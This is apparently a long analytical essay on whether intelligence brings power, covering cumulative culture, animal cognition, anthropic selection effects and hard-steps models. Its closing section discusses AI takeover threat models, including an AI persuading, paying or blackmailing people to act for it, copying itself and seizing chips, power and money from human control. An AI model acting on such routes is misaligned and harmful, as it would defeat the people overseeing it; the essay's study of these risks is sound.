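The anthropologists Boyd and Henrich and the ecologist Richerson argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat, though they agree that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees. To show how much there is to know, they describe how Inuit lived in the central Canadian Arctic. The best parkas came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was just thick enough. Snow houses needed a long, low entrance tunnel to keep the heat in. There were no trees, so people burned seal fat in lamps they carved from soapstone. Driftwood makes weak bows, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each one.

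Copying spares most individuals the trouble of discovering things for themselves, but evolutionary models show that this saving alone doesn't help a population to adapt. Suppose a skill is worth 10 units, and an individual uses up 3 units in working it out, which leaves 7. Copying uses up no units, but the copied skill may no longer suit the conditions. While copiers are rare, they do better than those who work things out, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy one another, and more of their skills are out of date. Once 30% of copied skills are useless, copiers also get 7 units on average, so copying stops spreading and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

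Copying brings a larger advantage only if it improves the skills themselves. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people can work out the easy things and copy the difficult ones, or make small changes to a good design. They can also copy whoever is most successful without knowing why that person succeeds. A boy might copy the thickness, taper and sinew work of his uncle's powerful bow when only the sinew work matters, and still end up with a better bow.

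Over many generations, this produces cumulative culture, knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes it as a ratchet because each innovation builds on earlier ones.

Luck can contribute as much to an invention as insight does. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his kayak so that he could aim a gun from it. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it worked poorly. Younger hunters copied him, but were so embarrassed by their crude plates that they hid them below the waterline. There the plates kept the kayaks steady, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

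People may also benefit from customs they don't understand. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish, which protects them from poisoning, but they give different reasons for doing so. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of people to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Later people in each chain made faster wheels, though they understood the physics no better. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes from such experiments that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for this kind of improvement. Real toolmakers do understand part of what they do, however. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood questioned Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania and found that they understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not all.

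Both explanations include reasoning and learning from others, so they are more similar than their names suggest. The best way to decide between them is to find cases in which people had one of these abilities without the other.

### Toddlers compared with apes

Toddlers have human brains but have learned little from their culture. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German toddlers with chimpanzees and orangutans on the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Pika's team later gave to ravens. On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden food, the toddlers and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the toddlers scored about 74% and the apes 33–36%. The chimpanzees were better than the toddlers at using a stick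 to reach food and at adding quantities.

The results suggest that the human advantage begins with learning from other people, rather than simply with more general intelligence. This learning then makes older children and adults better at everything else.

The study can't show how much of adults' reasoning comes from culture, though, because children's brains also keep developing for many years. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had much less growing left. The experimenters were also human, so only the children were reading the gaze and gestures of their own species. *The origins of human cumulative culture* also reverses the usual order of cause and effect, arguing that most of these social skills exist to some degree in other species and that humans evolved stronger versions because they already depended on shared knowledge.

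### Explorers who starved and tools that disappeared

In 1845 the British explorer John Franklin set out to find a sea route through the Arctic. Ice trapped his ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had raised children in that region for at least 700 years, according to Boyd in *Culture*. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, but he got the Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and his crew survived.

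Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to learn, so the difference in knowledge must have mattered. But a crew of 129, some of them ill and perhaps suffering from lead poisoning, also needed far more food in one place than a small Inuit band. Amundsen's success is also evidence that intelligence matters, since no chimpanzee could learn in a lifetime what he learned in two winters.

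A population can also lose knowledge that it still needs. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but couldn't make them. For about forty years the Polar Inuit couldn't hunt caribou and caught few fish, though the streams were full of them, and their population shrank. Nothing suggests that they became less intelligent during that time. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population grew.

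The case of Tasmania is more famous and more doubtful. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia its people stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In 2004 Henrich proposed that a population of about 4,000 was too small to keep difficult skills alive. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average skill changes in each generation by

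−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β measures how much learners vary. Most learners end up worse than the expert, but in a large population somebody is likely to do better through luck or talent, and the next generation copies that person. The skill holds steady when *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 1,700 learners if α is eight times β and about 4,600 if α is nine times β. An island of 4,000 people could therefore keep one skill and lose another that was only slightly harder to copy.

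The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived. They may have used bone points to make warm clothing and needed them less as the climate warmed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that studies of hunter-gatherers don't consistently show more complex tools in larger populations. Henrich's model describes something that could happen, but the Polar Inuit are much better evidence than the Tasmanians that people lose useful knowledge, because they started using the lost tools again as soon as they could.

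### When cumulative culture began

In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault investigated when our ancestors began to make stone tools too complex for one person to invent. They counted the steps in making tools from the last 3.3 million years and compared them with what other primates and inexperienced human toolmakers achieve without building on the work of earlier generations. The ancient tools became clearly more complex than this only after about 600,000 years ago. That date depends on how well modern volunteers represent ancient toolmakers, and the true date may be earlier if people first developed complex skills with wood or hides.

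On this dating, cumulative culture began before brains reached their modern size. Boyd and colleagues suggest that culture helped brains grow over the last 500,000 years, because there was more and more worth learning.

But cumulative culture also began long before humans became dominant, so an explanation based on culture has to account for that delay. The reason may be partly that compounding growth is hard to notice for a long time. A stock of knowledge that doubled every 30,000 years would grow about a millionfold in 600,000 years, and half of the increase would come in the last 30,000.

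### Bees and chimpanzees that learned what they could not invent

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing cases of animals building up behaviour that individuals couldn't learn alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge part of this claim.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built boxes of sugar water that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then pushing a red one. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward by itself. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained a few bees by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a trained one, 5 learned to open the box, although they never got a reward for the first step.

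van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 animals managed this in three months, although wooden balls lay all around. The researchers then taught one female in each group, and 14 others learned. Each of the 14 had first seen the machine work at least nine times. It was still difficult for them. One chimpanzee saw others succeed 406 times and never managed it.

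These results count against the view that apes never copy a method and only reinvent what they could have worked out alone. However, a chimpanzee might eventually have solved the machine without help if given more than three months. In both experiments, humans also had to supply the invention, and no animal improved on it in a way that others could build on. Animals can evidently learn things from others that they couldn't work out alone, but this doesn't show that they accumulate such knowledge. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* still describes the evidence for cumulative culture in animals as limited and contested.

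Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think this argument focuses on the wrong abilities. They conclude that some animals also accumulate changes and copy accurately, so these abilities probably can't explain human dominance. They think human culture is special because it never has to stop developing. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already suggested a link between open-endedness and what makes human culture distinctive.

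In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives leafcutter ants as an example of an animal tradition that changes over generations. A young queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs also change and grow more complex. But Morgan thinks animal traditions eventually run into limits because animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences or goals within goals. People do this even when making breakfast, which involves getting out the pots, measuring the ingredients, cooking and serving, each with its own steps.

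The ants are a poor example of culture, since their fungus changed by genetic evolution and not because the ants learned anything. But the general point is good, because it explains how animals could have culture for millions of years and gain so little from it. If animal cultures stop developing because animals can't plan in nested steps, then a difference between individual minds explains why only human culture kept developing, which is closer to Pinker's view. Nobody has yet shown that this is what limits animal cultures. Researchers could test it by checking whether chimpanzees that copy a three-step task can also copy one with smaller tasks inside each step.

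### What the growth of human brains shows

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that as human brains became better designed, further increases in their size became more useful. Natural selection should divide the body's energy between the brain, the immune system and everything else so that a little more energy would be equally useful anywhere. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and further thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. But human brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

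He also sees no sign that intelligence became much harder to improve. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improvement had become much harder, other species should nearly have caught up with us, just as many species have evolved similarly effective poisons. Each improvement must also have been useful by itself. A mutation that raises reproduction by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population, so most mutations that help only slightly are lost. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance, and needs about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals.

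How much this proves depends on what else changed. Suppose that fitness rises by the same amount each time the brain's output doubles, so that returns diminish quite strongly. If a brain has size *x* and design quality *e*, its benefit is *a* ln(*ex*) and its burden is *cx*, where *a* and *c* are constants. Selection favours the size at which *a*/*x* = *c*, which is *x* = *a*/*c*. This size doesn't depend on *e*, so a better design wouldn't make the brain larger. If design alone made brains grow, returns must have diminished more slowly than this, as Yudkowsky says. But *c* may have fallen too, because our ancestors got more energy from their food once they ate more meat and learned to cook. If this cut *c* to a third, brains would have tripled even with strongly diminishing returns.

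All of these returns are measured in descendants. Yudkowsky distinguishes the effect of a larger brain on thinking from the effect of better thinking on reproduction, and he notes that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann had only one child. Reproductive success, in turn, does not necessarily bring power. Trees in a forest grow tall because a short tree among tall ones gets little light, but the forest as a whole gets no more light than if they had all stayed short. If our ancestors used their intelligence mainly to outwit rivals and attract mates, their brains could have grown for two million years without giving humans as a group any more control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates could make natural selection favor small mental advantages more strongly than their use in solving other problems would.

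The timeline fits this distinction between fitness and power. Brains grew while our ancestors were rare, and the human population has increased roughly two-thousandfold since the first farmers, though brains have not grown any larger. So the growth of brains is good evidence that intelligence helped individuals have more descendants. It is only indirect evidence about power, though larger brains may have been necessary for the culture that came later.

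### Did humans cross a threshold?

In Pinker's account, reasoning, cooperation and language developed gradually, with no single threshold, each making the others more useful until their combined effect grew rapidly in modern humans. This process would not necessarily stop at the human level, so a better reasoner that also had allies and some way to act on the world would probably gain still more power.

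The cultural account does imply a threshold. In Henrich's model, a population builds up a skill when it gains more from rare improvements than it loses through poor copying. A few more learners, or slightly better copying, can turn a declining skill into an improving one without anyone becoming more intelligent. Researchers can look for this threshold in the histories of small populations and in copying experiments, so the account does more than restate that humans are exceptional. The model also implies that a species cleverer than humans might have little power if it were rare or taught its young badly, although an AI that learned from human writing would not have to build up its skills from nothing.

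If this threshold is what matters, crossing it may have been a one-time gain. Yudkowsky grants that the more we credit writing for nuclear weapons, the less we can credit larger brains. He imagines that a thousand beings that pass on 1% of what they learn outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, while a thousand that pass on everything might still not outdo a hundred million that pass on 1%. But he suggests that humans may be only just over the threshold. People can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, and the printing press seems to have brought great gains thousands of years after writing. He adds that culture and intelligence depend on each other. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transmit their skills directly from brain to brain.

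Open-endedness looks like a more absolute threshold, since a culture either has limits on what it can discover or it doesn't. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky replies that some people never understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could work through every step of a simulation of von Neumann's brain and still not understand linear algebra. So even if there is no fixed limit on what a species' culture might discover, there can still be a lot of room for minds that discover it sooner.

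## Does our own existence bias the evidence?

Our own existence biases the evidence from the human case. Anyone who studies whether intelligence brings power belongs to a species whose intelligence led to science, and this would be true even if intelligence very rarely had that result. We can therefore learn from human success that intelligence can bring power, but hardly anything about how often it does. Crows, dolphins and octopuses are better evidence of how often intelligence brings power, because our existence depends much less on how those animals turned out.

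An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Carl Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* explains it by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably not find any on Earth, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because intelligent creatures always live in a world where intelligence evolved.

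### Is human-level intelligence easy to evolve?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had used to predict human-level AI. In outline, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
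4. Engineers will therefore probably produce it before long.

The selection effect threatens the second step. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. Either way, every civilisation will find that its ancestors evolved intelligence.

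It seems to follow that we can't learn from human evolution which possibility is true, but philosophers disagree about this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

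According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you look at your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only one person in a hundred is. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

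The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. Before you look at your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is 50%.

Under the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the existence of humans is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence is hard to evolve, someone who accepts this assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't. The assumption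 doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable, though. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and if intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few observers would live on a planet where it had taken so long.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion from almost no data. The self-indication assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. The assumption is hard to accept because it makes fossils and experiments nearly irrelevant, so the rest of this section relies on self-sampling.

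### Why other clever animals are better evidence

If human intelligence required some ability, humans were bound to find that it had evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it had evolved in any other lineage. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth should make us think the 100% figure is a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure.

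Shulman and Bostrom apply this to octopuses, crows and elephants. These animals and humans all descend from a wormlike ancestor, and complex learning, memory and tool use evolved from it both in our own line and outside it. Evolving a brain like a crow's or an elephant's from a simple nervous system is therefore probably not extraordinarily difficult.

Shared ancestry weakens this conclusion. Nervous systems may have evolved only once (though some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs separately), and that one origin could have been a fluke. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which those lineages inherited from a common ancestor. Some equally obscure inheritance may have made both octopus and human intelligence possible.

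The brains of crows and octopuses may also be a poor foundation for greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. No other living animal has evolved from a crow's level of ability to a human's, so our own case is the only evidence we have about that step, and the selection effect applies to it in full.

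### From evolving intelligence to gaining power

Shulman and Bostrom discuss how easily intelligence evolves, so applying their reasoning to whether it brings power is an inference that goes beyond their paper. Imagine a thousand planets, each with a species as clever as the first *Homo sapiens*. Perhaps 900 of these species eventually dominate their planets, or perhaps only one does. In both cases, scientists who ask whether intelligence brings power will find that their own species is dominant, because comparing skulls from every continent and dating fossils requires a species with ships, laboratories and enough spare food to support scientists.

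The bias is less strict for power than for intelligence, because a creature must be intelligent to ask whether intelligence brings power, but it doesn't have to be powerful. People in Africa 200,000 years ago could have compared themselves with lions and concluded that intelligence doesn't bring power. However, dominant species usually become numerous. By common estimates, more than nine in ten of all the people who have ever lived were born after farming began. So even if most intelligent species stay weak, a thinker picked at random may well belong to one that became powerful.

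This bias affects estimates of how often clever species become powerful much more than explanations of how humans became powerful. For example, the Polar Inuit's experience after they lost the ability to make kayaks and bows is good evidence of what knowledge does for people, whether human dominance was likely or a fluke.

### Four clever lineages, none of them dominant

We can learn little from the human case about how often intelligence leads to dominance, so it makes sense to leave it out and count the others. Crows, parrots, whales and dolphins, and octopuses and their relatives can be treated as four lineages. None of them is dominant in the sense of having an outsized effect on the numbers, ranges and living conditions of other species. If each independently had the same chance *p* of becoming dominant by now, the probability that none would be is (1 − *p*)⁴.

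| Chance of dominance for each lineage | Probability that none of the four is dominant |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 96% |

That none of the four lineages became dominant is about 15 times as likely if each had a 1% chance of doing so as if each had a 50% chance. Someone who started out thinking these two views equally likely should end up about 94% confident in the 1% view. But the same result is only about 1.5 times as likely with a 1% chance as with a 10% chance. Four lineages can give us evidence against the idea that clever animals usually become dominant, but they are too few to tell us whether dominance is merely unlikely or extremely rare.

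The ratio of 15 to 1 is also too high, because the lineages aren't fully independent. Crows and parrots are both fairly small flying birds, and whatever limits one probably limits the other. Counting them as one case reduces the ratio to about 8 to 1. If the same obstacle held back all four lineages, they would count as one case and the ratio would be 2 to 1.

Intelligence may also bring power only once a species can accumulate knowledge as humans do, and the four may all fall below that threshold. We would then expect all of them to be weak. If there is an even chance that such a threshold exists and that none of the four has reached it, the probability of seeing no dominant lineage is 53% on the first view and 98% on the second. The ratio of the second probability to the first then falls below 2 to 1.

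The first species to dominate may also prevent others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first dominant species always shuts out its rivals, then any species that asks this question will find that no other species dominates. It would see four weak lineages whatever the true value of *p*, so seeing them would not be evidence about *p*.

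But humans can't have held other animals back before humans became powerful. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, dates a marked increase in relative brain size among dolphins and their close relatives to 15–20 million years ago. Parrots' abilities probably go back to an ancestor that lived 30–40 million years ago. If each lineage had had an even chance of becoming dominant in every million years, the probability that neither would do so in ten million years would be about one in a million. Intelligence like theirs evidently doesn't bring dominance quickly, though it might do so very slowly.

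### Was human-like intelligence to be expected?

Scientists who argue about how likely human-like intelligence was to evolve have mostly wanted to know whether to expect it on other planets. They often define it as the ability to build a radio telescope, which takes technology and organisation as well as a clever mind. So their dispute is partly about whether clever animals tend to become powerful.

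The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution was likely to produce human-like intelligence. In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he argues that evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions because few others work. Sabre-toothed hunters, for instance, evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals.

In a 1995 debate, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". The biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed, replying that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart. Of more than 28 phyla (the main divisions of the animal kingdom), he said, intelligence had clearly evolved only in the one that includes vertebrates, with cephalopods a doubtful case. Within that phylum, he considered only primates highly intelligent. Later tests on crows and parrots suggest this count was too low, though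 humans are still the only species to have built a radio telescope.

In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver sides with Mayr. The main fossil evidence for a trend towards intelligence is a chart on which relative brain size rises over 200 million years, with humans at the top. Lineweaver objects that people chose to plot brain size because it is the feature in which humans are extreme. In the same way, elephants could plot nose length and find a trend towards trunks. Apart from the line that leads to humans, most of the lines on the chart are flat.

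Birds, dolphins, and the group that contains carnivores and hoofed mammals are exceptions, since their brains grew after they split from our lineage. Lineweaver attributes this growth to shared ancestry. Dolphins and humans shared some 500 million years of evolution in the genes that build brains before their lineages split. Both inherited the same limited set of genetic switches, so some of these were likely to change in the same way.

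This is a good reason not to extrapolate from dolphins to another planet, where life would have inherited none of those switches. It matters less for comparisons between animals on Earth. Shared genes may explain how large brains could evolve several times, but natural selection still had to favour them each time. Octopuses are also hard to explain this way. Mussini notes that their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain.

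### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. The average time needed to evolve intelligent observers has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history, so Carter concluded that it is much longer. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their stars died.

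Carter explained the long average time for intelligence to evolve by "hard steps", essential changes that would each be unlikely to happen while the planet remains habitable. He first proposed one or two, including the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Later estimates gave the Earth only about another billion habitable years, which puts humans nearer the end of the available time and allows for more steps. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) reflects this change.

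Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows how the selection effect hides the difficulty of each step. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, two locks took less than a tenth of an hour each, and the other three took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The 100-hour lock looked no harder than the 1-hour lock, and a lock that took a million years on average would look much the same.

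The time left over at the end is more useful. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so among planets that complete them within a habitable period *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Humans appeared on Earth about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of roughly 5.6 billion. By that point, 80% of successful planets would have finished if there were one hard step, about 21% if there were seven, and about 1% if there were twenty. Twenty hard steps would probably have left humans much closer to the end of the habitable period.

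Hard steps also tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, so more than one is very unlikely to have happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split. If one did happen then, crows and dolphins may have come as far as most clever animals ever do.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) applies a more detailed statistical model to the dates of several major transitions. It finds that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Like Carter's model, this one assumes very little beforehand about how long such transitions normally take, and the result depends partly on that choice.

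### Did the Earth have to become habitable first?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that Carter dismissed the shorter waiting time too quickly. Carter could think of no particular reason why humans would arrive so late if they were likely to evolve, but geologists can suggest several. One is that oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need more than half of today's level to live, and open fires need almost 90% of it. The air has therefore suited humans for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history, so their late arrival would not be surprising.

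Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that happened only once must have been improbable. The first lineage to take it may have prevented others from following, as humans may have done to Neanderthals. Or other lineages may have taken it too, then died out without a trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired their light-harvesting structures directly from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done so separately about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know.

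Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, since otherwise that rise would be a hard step. And oxygen doesn't explain why another 400 million years passed before any animal built a civilisation.

Mussini lists four preconditions for civilisation: high general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture. From fossil braincases and comparisons between living species, he concludes that all four came together in at least eight lineages, all within roughly the last 100 million years. These are octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes, and the monkeys of the Old World and of the Americas. He thinks this happened because the number of species grew, not because the climate or oxygen levels changed. With more species, more lineages could evolve larger or smaller brains,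 and more of them happened to reach high intelligence.

Humans then evolved less than ten million years after their lineage split from that of chimpanzees, with perhaps more than a billion habitable years left. Mussini infers that this last step was far less improbable than the origin of life, and a rough calculation supports him. If one hard step had remained, then on planets where it succeeded, it would have been about equally likely to happen at any point in the available time. Mussini estimates that when humans appeared, clever social animals had existed for at most 100 million of a possible 1,300 million years. A hard step would have had about an 8% chance of happening that early.

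That is modest evidence, and the true habitable period may be shorter. A selection effect could also make an improbable step look quick. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that this happens when the step competes with a faster change that leads to a dead end, because the step can then succeed only if it happens first. Seven of Mussini's eight lineages also haven't produced a civilisation, although parrots probably had the preconditions well before apes did.

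## Which limits on animal intelligence also apply to AI?

Most of the limits that hold back clever animals either don't apply to AI or apply in a different form. An AI system doesn't have to grow up or die of old age, and people can copy it together with everything it has learned. It does need energy and some way to act on the world, and for these it depends on chips, electricity, money and people's permission. Whether an AI would gain power by becoming more intelligent therefore depends heavily on who controls these things.

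### From food and bodies to chips and permission

| Limit on animals | Does it apply to AI? | What AI depends on instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy for the brain | Yes, but no stomach sets the ceiling | Electricity and money |
| Slow growth | Only to the first copy, which developers have to train | Chips and investors |
| Short life | No | People who keep it running |
| Unsuitable body | Partly | Software, robots and people who act for it |
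| Small numbers | No | Chips and electricity |
| Learning lost at death | No, but current models keep little of what they learn in use | Stored data and further training |

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and is orders of magnitude more efficient than today's AI, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). But inefficiency limits a machine on a power grid less than it limits an animal. If an AI needed a thousand times as much power as a brain to do the same work, a year's electricity would cost about $17,500 at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than many people earn. No animal could eat a thousand times as much, however useful the extra thinking was. Larger brains also tend to leave animals with fewer young, whereas a company that builds a more useful model has a reason to run more copies of it.

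Engineers disagree about how much more efficient computers could become. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* replies that this misapplies the physical limit, because the connections between neurons do a kind of calculation that needs far more energy than he allowed for. If so, chips can't exceed the brain's efficiency by as much as he suggested, though companies could still build more power stations to run them.

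Growth limits AI much less than it limits animals. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of the human birth canal, which can't widen much without making it harder to walk. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's energy supply limits growth in the womb more than her pelvis does. Neither limit applies to an AI, and developers can sometimes give it ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Training a model does take time and money before it earns anything, and investors support it until then, much as parents feed their young. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) points out that a trained model can be copied nearly instantly, while raising a human adult takes about 20 years.

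The number of copies depends on the supply of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on it about 2.5-fold. Total computing power therefore grows about 3.75-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months. A population of animals that grows by 5% a year takes 14 years to double. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if all these trends lasted another decade, then for every copy companies can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth. Spending can't grow that fast forever, but after even a few more years of such growth, AI would be unlikely to be held back by having too few copies.

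What an octopus learns is usually lost when it dies. Developers can save an AI's memory, restore it after a failure and use the experience of one copy to train all the others. However, Genewein and colleagues list poor continual learning among the practical weaknesses of today's models. A model that works out how to do something during a task may not retain it unless someone stores the result or trains the model further.

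The lack of a body is a more serious restriction. A program can't lift a brick, although it can send instructions to machines and people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would begin by persuading, paying or blackmailing people to act for it, and later control robots. Their example of an AI getting money is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X. It came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations, though its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money.

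Even with good robots, an AI can't hurry some things. Genewein and colleagues note that building takes time and materials, and that experiments on living things, economies or the weather have to run at real-world speed unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. For example, an AI studying ageing in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age, even if it thought a thousand times faster than a biologist.

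### A world built for intelligent agents

However well a crow reasons, it can't hire other animals or persuade them with arguments, because they don't read, trade or keep promises. An AI, however, starts in a world that people have built for intelligent agents. People run banks, laboratories and power stations largely through written messages and software, so an AI that can write and program could use many of the same channels as an office worker. We can therefore infer little from the weakness of crows and dolphins about how much power an AI of similar or greater intelligence could gain online.

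The animal evidence is more useful against the general claim that intelligence brings power whatever an agent's circumstances, because chimpanzees are clever and leopards still kill them. Anyone who argues that AI will gain power therefore has to say what it will have besides intelligence, such as money, allies or access to machines. Animals that are no cleverer than their rivals can also beat them through numbers and cooperation, as when a crowd of chimpanzees drove off a gorilla.

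Livestock are a closer comparison than wild animals for an AI that needs permission to act, because wild animals don't need anyone's permission. Livestock outweigh all wild mammals because people feed and breed them, but they have almost no control over their lives. Billions of copies of an AI could be in much the same position, as numerous as their owners wanted but no more powerful than cattle. The comparison fails once the AI understands how it is controlled, because cattle can't work out who owns them, what the owner wants or how the gate works.

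Yudkowsky and Soares think AI escapes so many biological limits that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity. It could make many copies of itself that work together without rest, and it would think faster than we do. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could quickly rival humanity in numbers and resources, and so defeat us.

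The figure for transistors exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because a single step of reasoning takes an enormous number of switches. Still, most of the advantages on this list are real. It is harder to go from having many fast copies to controlling the chips, power stations and bank accounts that keep them running, because people control those at the start. According to Lawfare, one question Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

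### Does power come from technology rather than intelligence?

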